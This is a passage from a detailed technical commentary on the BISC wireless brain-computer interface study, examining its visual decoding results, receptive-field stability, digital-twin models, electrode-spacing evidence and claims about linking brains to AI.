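A new grating appeared 20 times a second, so 2.27 bits per grating gives about 45 bits per second. Multiplying is valid because each orientation was random and independent of the one before. If the stripes had rotated smoothly, each grating would have been partly predictable from the last, and multiplying would have counted some information twice.

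The maximum of 5.17 bits depends on how many bins the team chose. Using 15° bins would lower it to log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits, even though the mutual information hardly changed for any bin width up to 15°. The ratio of 2.27 to 5.17 bits, or 44%, is therefore not the share of the available information that the decoder extracted.

The rate also depends on how fast the pictures changed. Slower changes would probably have given more bits per grating but fewer gratings per second. The rate measures information about a picture the experimenter chose, not how fast the monkey could send a message. Each estimate needs the full 200 ms of signal, so a live version of the decoder would run at least 200 ms behind the screen.

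### Was the error 9.1° or 12.5°?

To get a single estimate from the 36 probabilities, the team took their circular mean, which treats 179° and 1° as 2° apart. *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface with 65,536 electrodes and 1,024 channels* gives the root mean square error of these estimates as 9.1° in its text but 12.5° in its graph of the errors. The preprint's text also gives 9.1°, and its supplement does not explain the difference. The team has released the recordings and analysis scripts behind its figures, so other researchers could recalculate the error.

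Either value is far better than guessing. Random guesses would have an error of about 52° (90° divided by √3).

The error also provides a check on the 45 bits per second. Jung and colleagues describe θ in their formula as the predicted orientation, which suggests that they may have calculated the remaining uncertainty from the network's own probabilities. If so, overconfident probabilities would make the information rate look higher than it was. They wouldn't distort the error, which measures how far the estimates are from the true orientations.

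For a given root mean square error σ, the remaining uncertainty is greatest when the errors follow a bell curve, so the recordings carry at least log₂(180 / (4.13σ)) bits per grating, with σ in degrees. An error of 9.1° gives a minimum of 2.26 bits, almost exactly the published value. An error of 12.5° gives a minimum of 1.80 bits, or 36 bits per second.

The close match at 9.1° does not prove that figure correct, because an error of 12.5° could also go with 2.27 bits if most errors were small and a few were very large. But even on the less favourable figure, the recordings carried at least 36 bits of information per second about the gratings.

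### Mapping receptive fields with dots

A receptive field is the part of the view where a stimulus changes the activity of a neuron or, in this case, a channel. To map the receptive fields, the team showed the monkey a single black or white dot, 0.51° across, on a grey screen. Every 50 ms, the dot jumped to a random place within a 6° × 6° square to the lower right of the red spot.

For each channel and dot position, the analysis averages the channel's signal after every appearance of a dot at that position. Responses to earlier and later dots mostly cancel out because their positions were random. The averages show where a dot affects the channel and how long after it appears. One channel responded to a dot at the lower right about 40 to 80 ms after the dot appeared, judging by the strength of the channel's activity around 64 Hz.

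A session gave about 400 usable trials. The published descriptions don't make clear whether each trial had 30 or 40 dots, so the total was between 12,000 and 16,000. Dividing the square into about 140 dot-sized patches gives roughly 90 to 115 dots per patch.

The team then fitted a two-dimensional bell curve to each channel's map and took the curve's peak as the centre of the receptive field. Over V1, the fields were compact and their centres shifted gradually from one side of the array to the other. This was expected because neighbouring places in V1 receive signals from neighbouring places in the visual field, an arrangement called a retinotopic map.

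Channels outside V1 showed no clear receptive fields in this analysis, and Jung and colleagues suggest that the dots were too small to produce them. But when the team averaged the unfiltered voltage instead of the strength of one frequency band, they found receptive fields on more channels, many of them over V4. The earlier part of these responses came from a smaller area closer to the red spot, and the later part from a larger area further out. A decoder that used only gamma activity would miss some of what the chip picked up over V4.

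### How stable were the maps?

The team mapped the whole array on days 36 and 62 after surgery, and one quarter of it more finely on days 41 to 48. It described each receptive field by its eccentricity (its distance from the point where the monkey was looking) and its angle (its direction from that point). Between days 36 and 62, eccentricity changed by less than 0.05° and angle by less than 2.7°, on average.

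These changes are small. A 2.7° rotation moves a receptive field 2° from the centre of gaze by less than 0.1° across the view, a fifth of the width of a dot.

The maps also limit how far the chip can have moved on the brain. Eccentricity changed by about 0.17° for every millimetre of cortex, so sliding the chip more than about 0.3 mm in the direction of fastest change would have changed it by more than 0.05°. Even 0.3 mm is about ten times the spacing between neighbouring electrodes, so a shift too small for this comparison to rule out might still affect a decoder that relied on the finest detail.

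A response could weaken without its receptive field moving, so stable receptive fields don't establish that the rest of the signal was stable. The comparison also leaves out channels whose maps were too noisy. It included a channel only if a bell curve explained at least 20% of the variation in its map, so a channel that had stopped responding would be excluded rather than counted as unstable.

For a patient, it would matter more whether a decoder kept working without retraining. The team could test this by training the orientation decoder on an early session and using it unchanged several weeks later. Data from the first five weeks after surgery would be especially informative, because the tissue is healing then and a fibrous layer could begin to form under the chip, but the published comparison starts on day 36.

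### Thousands of photographs

Gratings and dots are useful for studying V1, but they reveal much less about areas that respond to complex shapes and colours. In five further sessions, the team showed the monkey colour photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to train image-recognition software. Each photograph filled a 10° square for 120 ms, and each trial showed 15 photographs with no gaps between them.

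The monkey completed about 1,000 trials per session, enough for 15,000 image presentations. The team used about 3,000 presentations to show 75 test photographs 40 times each. The rest showed training photographs, each only once per session, which is consistent with the reported 10,000 to 12,000 different images per session.

The team reduced each channel's response to a single number, the strength of its gamma activity. To calculate it, they filtered the signal to between 30 and 90 Hz, squared it and averaged it from 40 to 160 ms after the photograph appeared. That window is as long as the presentation but starts 40 ms later because signals take time to travel from the eye to the cortex.

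Before filtering, the team also "whitened" the recordings, which removes correlations between channels. Local differences become easier to see because activity common to the whole array no longer dominates. Each whitened channel is a weighted mixture of the original channels, though the method keeps it as close as possible to the channel it replaces.

### A digital twin of each channel

The team used these numbers to train a neural network to predict how strongly each channel would respond to any photograph. Jung and colleagues call the result a digital twin of the channel. The model takes an image and returns one number per channel, the expected gamma activity over 120 ms. It does not simulate a brain or reconstruct what the monkey saw.

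A neural network would need far more than 12,000 examples to learn to interpret photographs from scratch, so the team started with ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. It divides a photograph into a grid and outputs a list of visual features, such as edges, textures and colours, for each position.

A second part, the readout, converts these features into a prediction for each channel. It uses attention, the mechanism at the heart of transformer networks, in the following steps:

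1. The readout adds information about location to the features, then calculates two lists of numbers for every position in the photograph, a key and a value. All channels share this calculation.
2. Each channel has its own list of numbers, called a query, which it acquires during training. The readout compares the query with every key, and positions that match well get more weight.
3. The readout adds up the values according to these weights and converts the total into the channel's predicted response.

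Training can thus tune a channel's query to particular features and to one part of the picture, much like a receptive field. Only the query and the final conversion are specific to each channel, so the model has fewer values to learn per channel.

The team first trained the readout for 30 passes through the data while leaving the image network unchanged. It then trained both parts together at a lower learning rate, so the image network could adapt to the monkey's responses without losing what it had already learned about photographs.

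### Predicting responses to new photographs

The team tested the model on the 75 photographs left out of this training. Some of them may have been in ConvNeXt V2's earlier training data, because they also came from ImageNet, but the monkey's responses to them were not. The test is therefore a fair measure of whether the model can predict brain activity.

For each channel, the team averaged the 40 responses to each test photograph and compared the averages with the model's predictions. The mean correlation across 144 channels was 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Jung and colleagues consider this comparable to or better than the performance of similar models of single neurons in macaque V1.

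Averaging matters a great deal because a channel's response to the same photograph varied widely between showings. The team measured this with the explainable variance, the share of a channel's variance that comes from differences between photographs. The mean was 0.24, so about three-quarters of the variance was not a consistent response to the picture. The article cites values of 0.31 for single neurons in V1 and 0.32 for those in V4.

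The definition of explainable variance used here comes from the preprint's methods, which subtract the noise from the total variance before dividing by the total. The main text of the article instead divides the variance across repeats of the same image by the variance across all images, which would measure the noise. Of the two definitions, only the preprint's fits the results.

We can use the explainable variance to estimate how well a perfect model would do. Averaging 40 responses cuts the noise variance from 0.76 to 0.019, while the variance due to the photographs stays at 0.24. A perfect model would then have a correlation of √(0.24 / 0.259), or about 0.96, with the averages. The digital twin's correlation of 0.69 means that it accounts for about half of the variance a perfect model could explain.

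The same figures imply a correlation of roughly (0.69 / 0.96) × √0.24, or 0.35, between the model's prediction and the response to a single showing. This estimate is for one channel, and combining many could help, but a decoder working from single responses would have a noisier signal than 0.69 suggests.

### Selected channels, one animal

The team included only the 144 channels with an explainable variance of at least 0.1, which left out 112 of the 256 channels. The mean explainable variance over the whole array would be well below 0.24. It would be about 0.14 if none of the excluded channels responded to the photographs at all, and about 0.18 if they all fell just short of the threshold.

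Leaving out unreliable channels is reasonable when the aim is to study what the cortex responds to, since a model can't learn much from a channel that is mostly noise. The threshold applies to the brain's responses, not the model's predictions, so using it isn't the same as picking the channels on which the model did best. But the correlation of 0.69 describes the better half of the array, so users shouldn't expect it from a typical BISC channel.

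All the visual results come from one monkey, which limits how far they generalize. The standard deviation of 0.14 describes differences between channels on one chip, not how much the average would differ in another animal. Adding more channels or photographs from the same monkey would not measure that difference.

The chip's position probably has a large effect. Only about a third of the channels responded clearly to the gratings, most of them over V1, and the digital twins were more accurate for channels closer to V1. A chip entirely over V1 might therefore give more than 45 bits per second, while one mostly over V4 might give much less. The shape of the brain, how well the chip fits against it and the number of saturated channels could also change the result. Repeating the experiment in even two or three more monkeys would give some idea of the range.

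### Images that excite each channel most

Once the team had a model of each channel, it could use the model to search for the picture that should produce the strongest response, called a maximally exciting image. Showing a monkey every possible picture would be impossible, but a computer can quickly test small changes to an image.

The search begins with an image of random noise. The model calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect one channel's predicted response, and the program adjusts the pixels to raise that response. The team repeated this 500 times per image. After each step, they blurred the image slightly to prevent meaningless fine speckles. They also limited the overall contrast, since the program could otherwise increase the response just by making the image more intense.

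The resulting images for channels over V1 were small patches of stripes at a particular orientation, fading out towards the edges. These patterns, known as Gabor filters, also excite single V1 neurons most. The images for channels over V2 and V4 had more complicated shapes and contrasts between opposing colours.

This progression from simple to complex agrees with decades of research on the visual cortex. It also suggests that the channels picked up local activity that differed between areas. If all the channels had recorded the same widespread signal, the images should have looked much more alike.

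The individual images need more caution, especially those over V2 and V4, where the models were less accurate. A maximally exciting image shows what the model responds to, and the model explains only about half of the predictable variance even on the selected channels. Some of the detail could also come from ConvNeXt V2, which had learned to recognise complex shapes and colours before the team gave it any brain recordings.

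The team could test the images by showing them to the same monkey. Each image should produce a stronger response on its own channel than ordinary photographs or the images made for other channels do. The article reports no such test, so the images are still predictions about what the cortex under each electrode responds to.

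## Whether finer electrode spacing yields more information

BISC's electrodes are less than 30 µm apart, much closer together than those of most surface arrays. Neighboring electrodes lie over nearly the same neurons, so their field potentials should be almost identical, and the second electrode might add very little information.

The results described so far don't settle whether finer spacing yields more information, because the team decoded touch, arm movement and striped patterns from electrodes more than 400 µm apart. The team's main evidence that fine spacing helps comes from a further analysis of the dot experiment, in which they looked for waves of activity travelling across V1.

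### Measuring a wave from its phase

Activity in neighbouring patches of cortex often rises and falls at the same frequency but slightly out of step. If each patch lags a little behind the last, the peak of activity moves across the surface as a travelling wave. Earlier studies had measured such waves with electrodes millimetres or centimetres apart. The BISC team looked for much smaller waves in recordings from its closely spaced electrodes.

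The method relies on phase, which is how far an oscillation is through its cycle, measured as an angle from 0° to 360°. The team filtered each channel to the gamma band, here 30 to 90 Hz, and used the Hilbert transform, a standard calculation, to find the signal's phase at every moment.

At 60 Hz, a cycle lasts 16.7 ms, so an electrode that peaks 0.67 ms after its neighbour lags it by about 14.5°. If the neighbour is 29 µm to the left, the wave is moving right at about 4 cm per second.

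A single pair of electrodes is too noisy to trust and gives the speed in only one direction. Jung and colleagues therefore fitted a flat slope to the phases of all the electrodes within 80 µm of each channel:

θ = ax + by + ϑ

Here x and y are an electrode's coordinates, θ is its phase, and ϑ is a constant. The ratio of a to b gives the wave's direction, and √(a² + b²) gives its slope in degrees per micrometre. A circle of that radius holds 27 electrodes. Ordinary regression doesn't work because angles wrap around at 360°, so the program tried directions in steps of 5° and slopes in steps of 0.5° per micrometre, then kept the best fit.

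The team measured each wave's strength by the correlation between the fitted phases and the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. Waves were stronger over V1 than over V2. All the later tests used the one patch, of the 16 recorded, that had the strongest waves. In that patch, each dot position produced a different pattern of wave directions, even when the positions were adjacent.

The waves were weak on average. The colour scale on the published map of wave strength runs only from 0.08 to 0.12. A low average could hide strong but brief waves, but a program that can fit any direction and slope will find some wave even in pure noise. Shuffling the electrodes' positions and repeating the fit would show how much of the measured strength is real, but the published methods don't describe this check.

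The search was also biased towards short wavelengths. Its shallowest nonzero slope was 0.5° per µm, which corresponds to a wavelength of 720 µm. A wave longer than about 1.4 mm would match a slope of zero more closely, so the program would probably have recorded no wave. This makes it less surprising that the waves it found were finer than those in earlier studies.

### Predicting the dot's position

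To test whether the waves carry information about what the monkey saw, the team trained a neural network to predict the dot's position from them. Its first part, a convolutional network, scanned the map of wave directions for local patterns and summarised each 50 ms window as 128 numbers. A transformer then combined the summaries from successive windows, so the prediction could depend on earlier waves as well as the current one. The network output both a choice among fixed positions and an estimate of the dot's horizontal and vertical coordinates.

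The team trained the network on 80% of the trials, used 10% to tune it and tested it on the remaining 10%. The network could predict the position of individual dots, most accurately near the centre of the monkey's view.

The team then repeated the analysis with fewer electrodes. The full patch has an average spacing of 27.75 µm, and the thinned versions had average spacings of 55.5, 111 and 222 µm. *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface with 65,536 electrodes and 1,024 channels* reports three main results:

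- Wave patterns from five example dot positions formed more distinct clusters at full density than at lower densities (P = 2.1 × 10⁻⁶).
- The network predicted the dot's position more accurately at full resolution than at quarter resolution (P = 0.0077).
- Shuffling the order of the preceding dots and waves made its predictions less accurate (P = 0.046).

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. It doesn't measure the size of the effect. Estimated from the published statistics, the difference in decoding accuracy was about a third of a standard deviation, which is modest. Each average came from 144 values, probably one for each position in a 12 × 12 grid of dots. The test is therefore evidence that, in one patch of one monkey's brain, the advantage was fairly consistent across dot positions.

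The clusters are weaker evidence than their tiny P value suggests. The team made them with UMAP, which compresses complicated patterns into two coordinates while keeping similar patterns close together. The team also gave UMAP the correct dot positions and set it to pull different positions apart. With enough channels, a method like this can produce separate clusters even from data that contain little real information. The decoder is a fairer test because the team scored it on trials that were not used to train it.

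### Does the decoder use earlier dots?

Jung and colleagues interpret the effect of shuffling as a sign that the waves reflect recent stimuli as well as the current one. The statistical support is weak, because the P value was 0.046 and the threshold for this comparison in the preprint's methods was P < 0.01.

Even if the effect is real, it may have a simple explanation. A new dot appeared every 50 ms, but the response to each lasted up to about 90 ms, so the responses overlapped. The transformer could have learned to use the preceding window to work out which part of the current signal was left over from the previous dot. That would improve its predictions even if the waves stored no memory of the past. Shuffling also gives the network sequences unlike those it trained on, which alone could make it less accurate.

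Longer gaps between dots would help distinguish between these explanations. If earlier dots still affected the waves after the direct response had died away, the case for a lasting trace would be much stronger.

### Spacing or number of channels?

A more serious problem is that thinning the electrodes reduced the number of channels as well as increasing the spacing. The team chose random subsets from the same patch, so each doubling of the average spacing left a quarter of the electrodes. The four versions therefore had about 1,024, 256, 64 and 16 channels.

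More channels can help even if they all pick up the same brain signal, because each has its own electronic noise. Averaging 64 channels with independent noise cuts the noise to an eighth. The full patch has 64 times as many channels as the sparsest version, so it could have performed better simply because it was less noisy.

One way to check would be to average each 8 × 8 block of electrodes into a single signal. This would give 16 signals about 222 µm apart while keeping the noise reduction of all 1,024 electrodes. The fine spatial detail would matter if the decoder did much worse with these signals than with the original ones, and would be contributing nothing if it did as well.

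The wave analysis also works less well with fewer electrodes. The team recalculated the waves for each subset to keep out information from the full grid, but the methods section doesn't specify whether the 80 µm radius grew as the electrodes became sparser. If it stayed the same, a typical electrode had 26 neighbours within range at full density, six or seven at 55.5 µm and one or two at 111 µm. At 222 µm, about two-thirds of the electrodes would have had none. The fitted slope has three unknowns, so a meaningful test for a wave needs more than three electrodes.

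If the radius did grow, the analysis would have blurred together waves that differed over short distances. In either case, the decoder received a poorer measurement of the waves, so the result doesn't show that the recordings themselves contained less information about the dot. A decoder that used the voltages or gamma power directly might lose much less accuracy with fewer electrodes.

The size of the waves is another reason to doubt that finer spacing yields more information. Jung and colleagues describe spatial features a few hundred micrometres across in one place and patterns at a scale of tens of micrometres in another. Capturing a repeating pattern requires at least two electrodes per cycle. For a pattern that repeats every 300 µm, electrodes up to 150 µm apart would be enough in principle, and closer ones would mainly reduce noise. Only much finer patterns would need a spacing of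 28 µm.

The experiment also didn't test whether a fixed number of channels works better packed together or spread out, which is the comparison that matters most for designing an implant. Spreading them out would probably work better for locating a dot, because channels spread over more of V1 respond to a wider range of positions. The receptive-field maps showed that the preferred distance from the centre of gaze changes by only about 0.17° per millimetre of cortex. Across the dense patch it would change by about 0.15°, less than a third of the width of one dot.

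The team could test this with existing recordings, because it ran the dot experiment in sparse mode on days 36 and 62. It could train the same kind of decoder on the sparse channels over V1 and on an equal number of channels from the dense patch. Using gamma power instead of waves would keep the method from favoring either arrangement. The sessions were on different days, but the receptive fields were stable enough for a useful comparison.

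### Evidence from other surface arrays

In *Development of a neural interface for high-definition, long-term recording* (2020), Chiang, Won and colleagues compared density and coverage more directly. They placed an 8 × 8 array of electrodes, spaced 400 µm apart, over the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats and played 13 different tones. A classifier identified the tone from a single response 69% of the time, compared with 8% by guessing.

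The researchers then removed electrodes in two ways. In one test, they kept the remaining electrodes spread over the whole array. Subsets of four to seven electrodes often reached more than half the full accuracy, but getting within 5% of it took more than 50 of the 64. In the other test, they kept the spacing at 400 µm and used smaller and smaller squares of electrodes. The smallest squares did worse than the same number of electrodes spread over a wider area.

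In the rats, denser electrodes and wider coverage both helped, but with only a few channels it was better to spread them out. The experiment can't show whether placing electrodes less than 400 µm apart would have helped further, and Chiang and colleagues note that they didn't design it to find the best spacing.

They also measured how the difference between two electrodes' signals grew with the distance between them. The curve they fitted had a length scale of 2.49 mm, so signals changed gradually across the cortex. Extending the curve to shorter distances gives a rough idea of what BISC's spacing might add. Signals from electrodes 400 µm apart would differ by around 50 µV, while signals from electrodes 28 µm apart would differ by only about 8 µV, which is about the same as the noise below 1 kHz on a BISC channel in the 1,024-channel mode.

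The estimate is probably too pessimistic for BISC. The rat array lay on top of the dura, which blurs fine detail, and the measurements came from the pauses between sounds. BISC's electrodes are small and lie directly on the brain. Still, the estimate suggests that most of what neighbouring BISC electrodes record is shared, and that a decoder would need many repetitions or many channels to use the differences.

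There is good evidence that electrode spacings well below a millimetre can be useful. Tchoe, Bourhis and colleagues (2022), in *Human brain mapping with multithousand-channel PtNRGrids resolves spatiotemporal dynamics*, recorded from the part of a rat's cortex that receives signals from its whiskers, where each whisker has its own small column of cells. Using 1,024 electrodes 150 µm apart, they mapped which column responded when a puff of air moved a whisker, and the map matched the columns they later saw in stained tissue. They also found spiralling waves less than a millimetre across.

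Columns of that size are a good reason to space electrodes 150 µm apart. Reducing the spacing to 28 µm would require almost 30 times as many electrodes to cover the same area, and the whisker experiment doesn't indicate what the extra ones would add.

The BISC article also cites studies in which finer surface arrays improved the decoding of touch, movement and speech. These results are encouraging for high-density arrays in general. But the finest clinical grids that Tchoe and colleagues describe have electrodes about 4 mm apart, so an array can be much finer than a standard grid and still far coarser than BISC. Better speech decoding at a spacing of about a millimetre wouldn't show that a spacing of 28 µm improves it further.

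### Why BISC recorded no large-scale spiking

The case for such fine spacing would be much stronger if BISC had recorded large numbers of spikes. Electrodes 30 µm apart can pick up one neuron's spike at several points, and differences between the signals at those points help researchers tell neurons apart. The team designed BISC's amplifiers to be fast enough to follow spikes, so amplifier speed isn't the obstacle to recording them.

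An array called NeuroGrid has recorded spikes from the surface of rats' brains with electrodes 10 µm wide and 30 µm apart, almost the same dimensions as BISC's. It followed the spikes of what appeared to be individual neurons in freely moving rats for ten days. It also picked up spikes from the surface of two patients' brains during epilepsy surgery. The size and spacing of BISC's electrodes are therefore unlikely to be the whole problem.

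Distance is one possible cause. The top layer of the cortex contains few cell bodies, so a surface electrode is barely close enough to detect spikes. Any fluid or scar tissue beneath the chip would put the neurons out of range. NeuroGrid is only 4 µm thick and follows small irregularities in the brain's surface, but it recorded no spikes where it lay over large blood vessels. BISC is more than ten times as thick and contains silicon, so it probably leaves small gaps. The dense recordings in the monkey also took place about six weeks after surgery, long enough for tissue to grow under the chip.

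Noise could also hide the spikes. NeuroGrid's noise was about 3 µV at the frequencies of spikes, and its developers counted only spikes at least five times as large as the background. Applying the same rule to BISC's noise between 10 Hz and 4 kHz gives a threshold of about 38 µV in the 256-channel mode and 83 µV in the 1,024-channel mode. The comparison is rough because the frequency ranges differ, but BISC would clearly miss many spikes that NeuroGrid could detect, especially in its densest, 1,024-channel mode.

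The species may matter too. NeuroGrid recorded smaller spikes in people than in rats, and in human recordings of 8 and 20 minutes the spikes were too small to assign reliably to individual neurons. Spikes recorded from macaques might also be too small.

The best setting for finding spikes with BISC would be the lower-noise 256-channel mode with no pixels skipped, which would still place the electrodes 53 to 58 µm apart. Recording during surgery, just after the chip is placed, would avoid any tissue growth. If spikes appeared then but vanished over the following weeks, the problem would be the chip's contact with the brain. If no spikes appeared during surgery, noise or distance from the neurons would be a more likely cause.

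### Covering more of the cortex

Without spikes, the value of BISC's fine electrode spacing depends on how much field potentials vary over tens of micrometres. So far, the evidence that they vary enough to matter is weak. Dense spacing also clearly limits coverage. A dense recording covers about 0.8 mm² of cortex, and even the whole array covers only about 0.5 cm².

Many uses in patients would need an array that covers a larger area than BISC's. Tchoe and colleagues recorded activity from the human hand area with 1,024 electrodes spaced 1 mm apart. Their array covered 32 × 32 mm, about 20 times the area of BISC's. The areas that control speech also extend over several centimetres. Precision Neuroscience's Layer 7 array also spreads its 1,024 electrodes more widely than BISC does.

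BISC can't spread 1,024 channels evenly over its array. At the widest setting, the 1,024-channel mode records from groups of four closely spaced electrodes, and the groups are more than 400 µm apart. Averaging the four signals in each group would halve the noise, from 16.5 to about 8.3 µV. But the 256-channel mode already achieves 7.7 µV with a single electrode from each group, so the extra channels add almost no information unless the four signals differ in some useful way.

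Jung and colleagues propose two ways to cover more cortex. The first is to place several chips side by side. With the required gaps between them, four chips would fit in a 32 × 32 mm square, but their electrodes would cover only about a fifth of it. The current relay station also couldn't record from all four at once during a word or a hand movement.

The other proposal is to attach thin polyimide extensions that wire the chip to electrodes elsewhere. These could spread over more of the brain's surface or reach down into the brain. With 1,024 channels spaced 1 mm apart, an extension could cover as much area as the grid Tchoe and colleagues used, while keeping BISC's wireless link.

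Extensions would lose some of the advantages of a single chip. The signal would travel along millimetres or centimetres of wire before reaching an amplifier, exposing it to interference that BISC's short connections avoid. Every joint between chip and extension would be another place for fluid to get in, and the surgeon would have to insert a larger device. But if electrodes a few hundred micrometres apart capture most of the useful signal, a larger array with fewer electrodes per square millimetre would probably be more useful to patients than the present one.

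## Whether BISC links the brain to AI

Columbia promotes BISC as a link between the brain and AI. In Columbia Engineering's December 2025 release, Tolias says the chip delivers "high-bandwidth, minimally invasive read–write communication with AI and external devices". Shepard instead describes progress towards "a future where the brain and AI systems can interact seamlessly". A month later, Draper said in a headline that the implant lets people's thoughts talk to AI.

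In the experiments, the team trained each model to do one job and tested it on recordings held back from training. The closest to general-purpose AI was the image-recognition network inside the digital twins, which predicted the brain's responses instead of decoding them. The team didn't use a chatbot or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own). No animal controlled anything through a model, and no model's output went back into an animal's brain.

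"Read" is therefore a fair description, provided that "AI" means a specialised decoder. "Write" refers to circuits that nobody has yet reported using to influence a brain. According to the release, the study showed that BISC's recordings can feed systems that decode "complex intentions, perceptions, or states". The team decoded simple perceptions. The closest it came to decoding an intention was decoding the velocity of a monkey's arm, and it did not try to decode moods or other mental states.

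### What a two-way link would need

Testing a model on stored recordings can show that the recordings contain useful information. A usable link has to work while a person is thinking and acting, which is much harder.

Speed matters most for steering a cursor or robotic arm, because the user has to see an error in time to correct it. In KrASIA's *How far are brain-computer interfaces from restoring and extending human ability?*, the founders of StairMed, a Chinese implant company, say that the natural delay between brain and hand is about 100 ms and that their own electrodes record with a delay of tens of milliseconds. BISC's radio is fast enough, since it sends a packet of ten samples in about a microsecond. The decoders are much slower, with waits of 200 ms for orientation and 470 ms for arm movement.

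Other groups already decode people's brain signals in real time. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) describes Casey Harrell, who lost his speech to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons that control muscles. An implant from the BrainGate clinical trial turns his attempts to speak into synthesised words, and he can now talk for twelve hours at a stretch.

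A decoder also has to keep working from one day to the next. For BISC, the only evidence of this is indirect and comes from one monkey, whose receptive fields stayed stable. Harrell's long sessions suggest that a speech decoder can be reliable enough for daily life, though they don't show how often it needs retraining. Zhao Zhengtou, a StairMed founder, expects that a large model trained on many patients' recordings would give each new patient a better starting point. But such recordings are scarce. By Zhao's count, BrainGate has implanted its systems in only 40 to 50 people.

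Sending information into the brain is harder still, because a pulse of current conveys nothing unless the person can recognise it. Touch is relatively easy, because stimulating the hand area of the somatosensory cortex can feel like a touch on the hand. National Geographic's *He Lost His Sense of Touch in a Spinal Cord Injury* (2026) describes an experimental "double neural bypass" in Keith Thomas, who was paralysed from the chest down in a diving accident. *Brain implant lets a paralyzed man feed himself and pet his dog* (Toohey, 2026) reports that Thomas can now feed himself, drink from a cup and feel his dog's fur.

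Nobody knows how to stimulate the cortex so that a person receives a sentence or an idea, so for now an AI system would have to reply through the user's eyes and ears. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that physical skills would also be hard to transfer, because a pattern of activity copied from a pianist's cortex would have to match the recipient's own hands, muscles and way of correcting mistakes. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice but not replace it, and leaves open whether an implant could write facts into memory.

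Reading and writing also have to work together in a closed loop, in which the implant's next pulse depends on what it has just recorded. Jiang cites medical implants that already do this, including some that respond to abnormal activity in epilepsy. These implants regulate the brain but don't convey a message to the patient. In Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, the chief executive of the implant company CorTec says that a stroke patient has used one implant for both therapeutic stimulation and control of a computer, which he believes is a first. But two functions in one implant form a closed loop only if one depends on the other. Thomas's system comes closer, because it restores movement and touch together. The BISC team has not published any closed-loop system.

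Compared with all this, connecting a decoder to a chatbot is easy. Once an implant produces text, its user can send it to any AI system, as they could from a keyboard. AI can also help with the decoding. Zhao suggests that a decoder might only need to sort brain signals into a few dozen categories of word fragments, and a language model could then use the context to work out the words.

### Three different information rates

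BISC's radio link is fast, but its speed does not measure how quickly a person could communicate through the implant. The 108 megabits per second counts every bit the chip sends, including electronic noise, error-correction bits and nearly identical signals from neighbouring electrodes. The rate would be the same if the chip were recording no brain activity.

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 megabits per second, based on a million fibres that each fire 50 spikes a second at 2 bits per spike. BISC's data rate is almost the same, but the two figures measure different things, because the 2 bits per spike are information about what the eye sees.

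The 45 bits per second is also a rate of information about what an animal saw, not what it was trying to say, so it can't be compared with the speed of typing or talking.

A brain link's usefulness for communication depends on how fast a person can convey what they intend. The team hasn't measured this rate for BISC, but the arm experiment allows a rough estimate. If velocities follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.53 corresponds to −½ log₂(1 − 0.53²), or about 0.24 bits per estimate. The team smoothed the velocity over 200 ms, which leaves at most about five independent estimates a second, or roughly 1 bit per second. This figure is generous because the decoder used signals recorded after the moment being decoded, and the monkey had only one target, so it could choose only when to reach.

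Better figures exist for people. The text and speech figures in the table below come from Zheng and Meister, except the speech implant's rate, which is converted here from words per minute using their method. The scores for Neuralink's cursor game come from KrASIA. The pointing-test results come from *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, which tested an interface that needs no surgery.

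| Task | Bits per second | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant | 1.5 | 90 characters a minute |
| Speech implant | about 5 | 62 words a minute |
| Expert typing | 10 | 120 words a minute |
| Spoken narration | 13 | 160 words a minute |
| Neuralink cursor game, implant users | 9.5 | Score in the game |
| Neuralink cursor game, ordinary users | 8–10 | Score in the game |
| Pointing test, mouse | 4.8–6.4 | Difficulty of each target divided by time |
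| Pointing test, Brainfingers | 0.3–0.5 | Difficulty of each target divided by time |

The text and speech figures are based on five characters per word and one bit per character. One bit is low because readers can often guess the next letter in English text. If all 26 letters were equally likely each time, the handwriting implant's rate would be about 7 bits per second instead of 1.5. Neither implant's figure is adjusted for errors.

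Zheng and Meister also list 39 bits per second for natural speech, but that figure comes from a study of 17 languages that measured information differently. Comparing it with the speech implant's 5 bits per second would exaggerate the gap. In words per minute, the implant is about two-fifths as fast as narration.

Cursor scores depend just as much on the test. In grid games, the score is usually the number of correct clicks per second multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of squares, so one correct click a second on a grid of 1,000 squares scores about 10 bits per second. Pointing tests use a method that the psychologist Paul Fitts introduced in the 1950s. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains that Fitts measured in bits how difficult a target was to reach, then divided that by the time taken. The usual modern formula for difficulty is log₂(D/W + 1),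 where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. A target 2 cm wide and 14 cm away has a difficulty of 3 bits, and reaching it in 0.6 s scores 5 bits per second.

Ordinary people score 8 to 10 bits per second in one test and about 5 or 6 in the other, so scores are comparable only within the same test. Li Xue, StairMed's other founder, says that Neuralink's patients, at 9.5 bits per second, beat most healthy users. By her own figures, that score is within the ordinary range, though it is still remarkable for people with paralysis.

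### Would a faster link bring people closer to AI?

Elon Musk has said Neuralink's long-term purpose is to give people a brain link fast enough for them to become "symbiotic with AI". He thinks fingers convey information too slowly. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he predicted in 2024 that implants would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit within about five years. Merge Labs, a startup backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, is also pursuing a closer link between people and machines, but with ultrasound that reads and modulates brain signals.

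Li makes a different argument for integration, based on control. She compares a person working with AI to someone in a self-driving car who names the destination but can always take the wheel. On this view, the link must be quick and reliable but may not need to carry much information.

Zheng and Meister, two neurobiologists at the California Institute of Technology, think Musk has misidentified the bottleneck. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, whatever the task. Their measure counts only differences that affect the outcome, so it includes which key a typist presses but not how hard.

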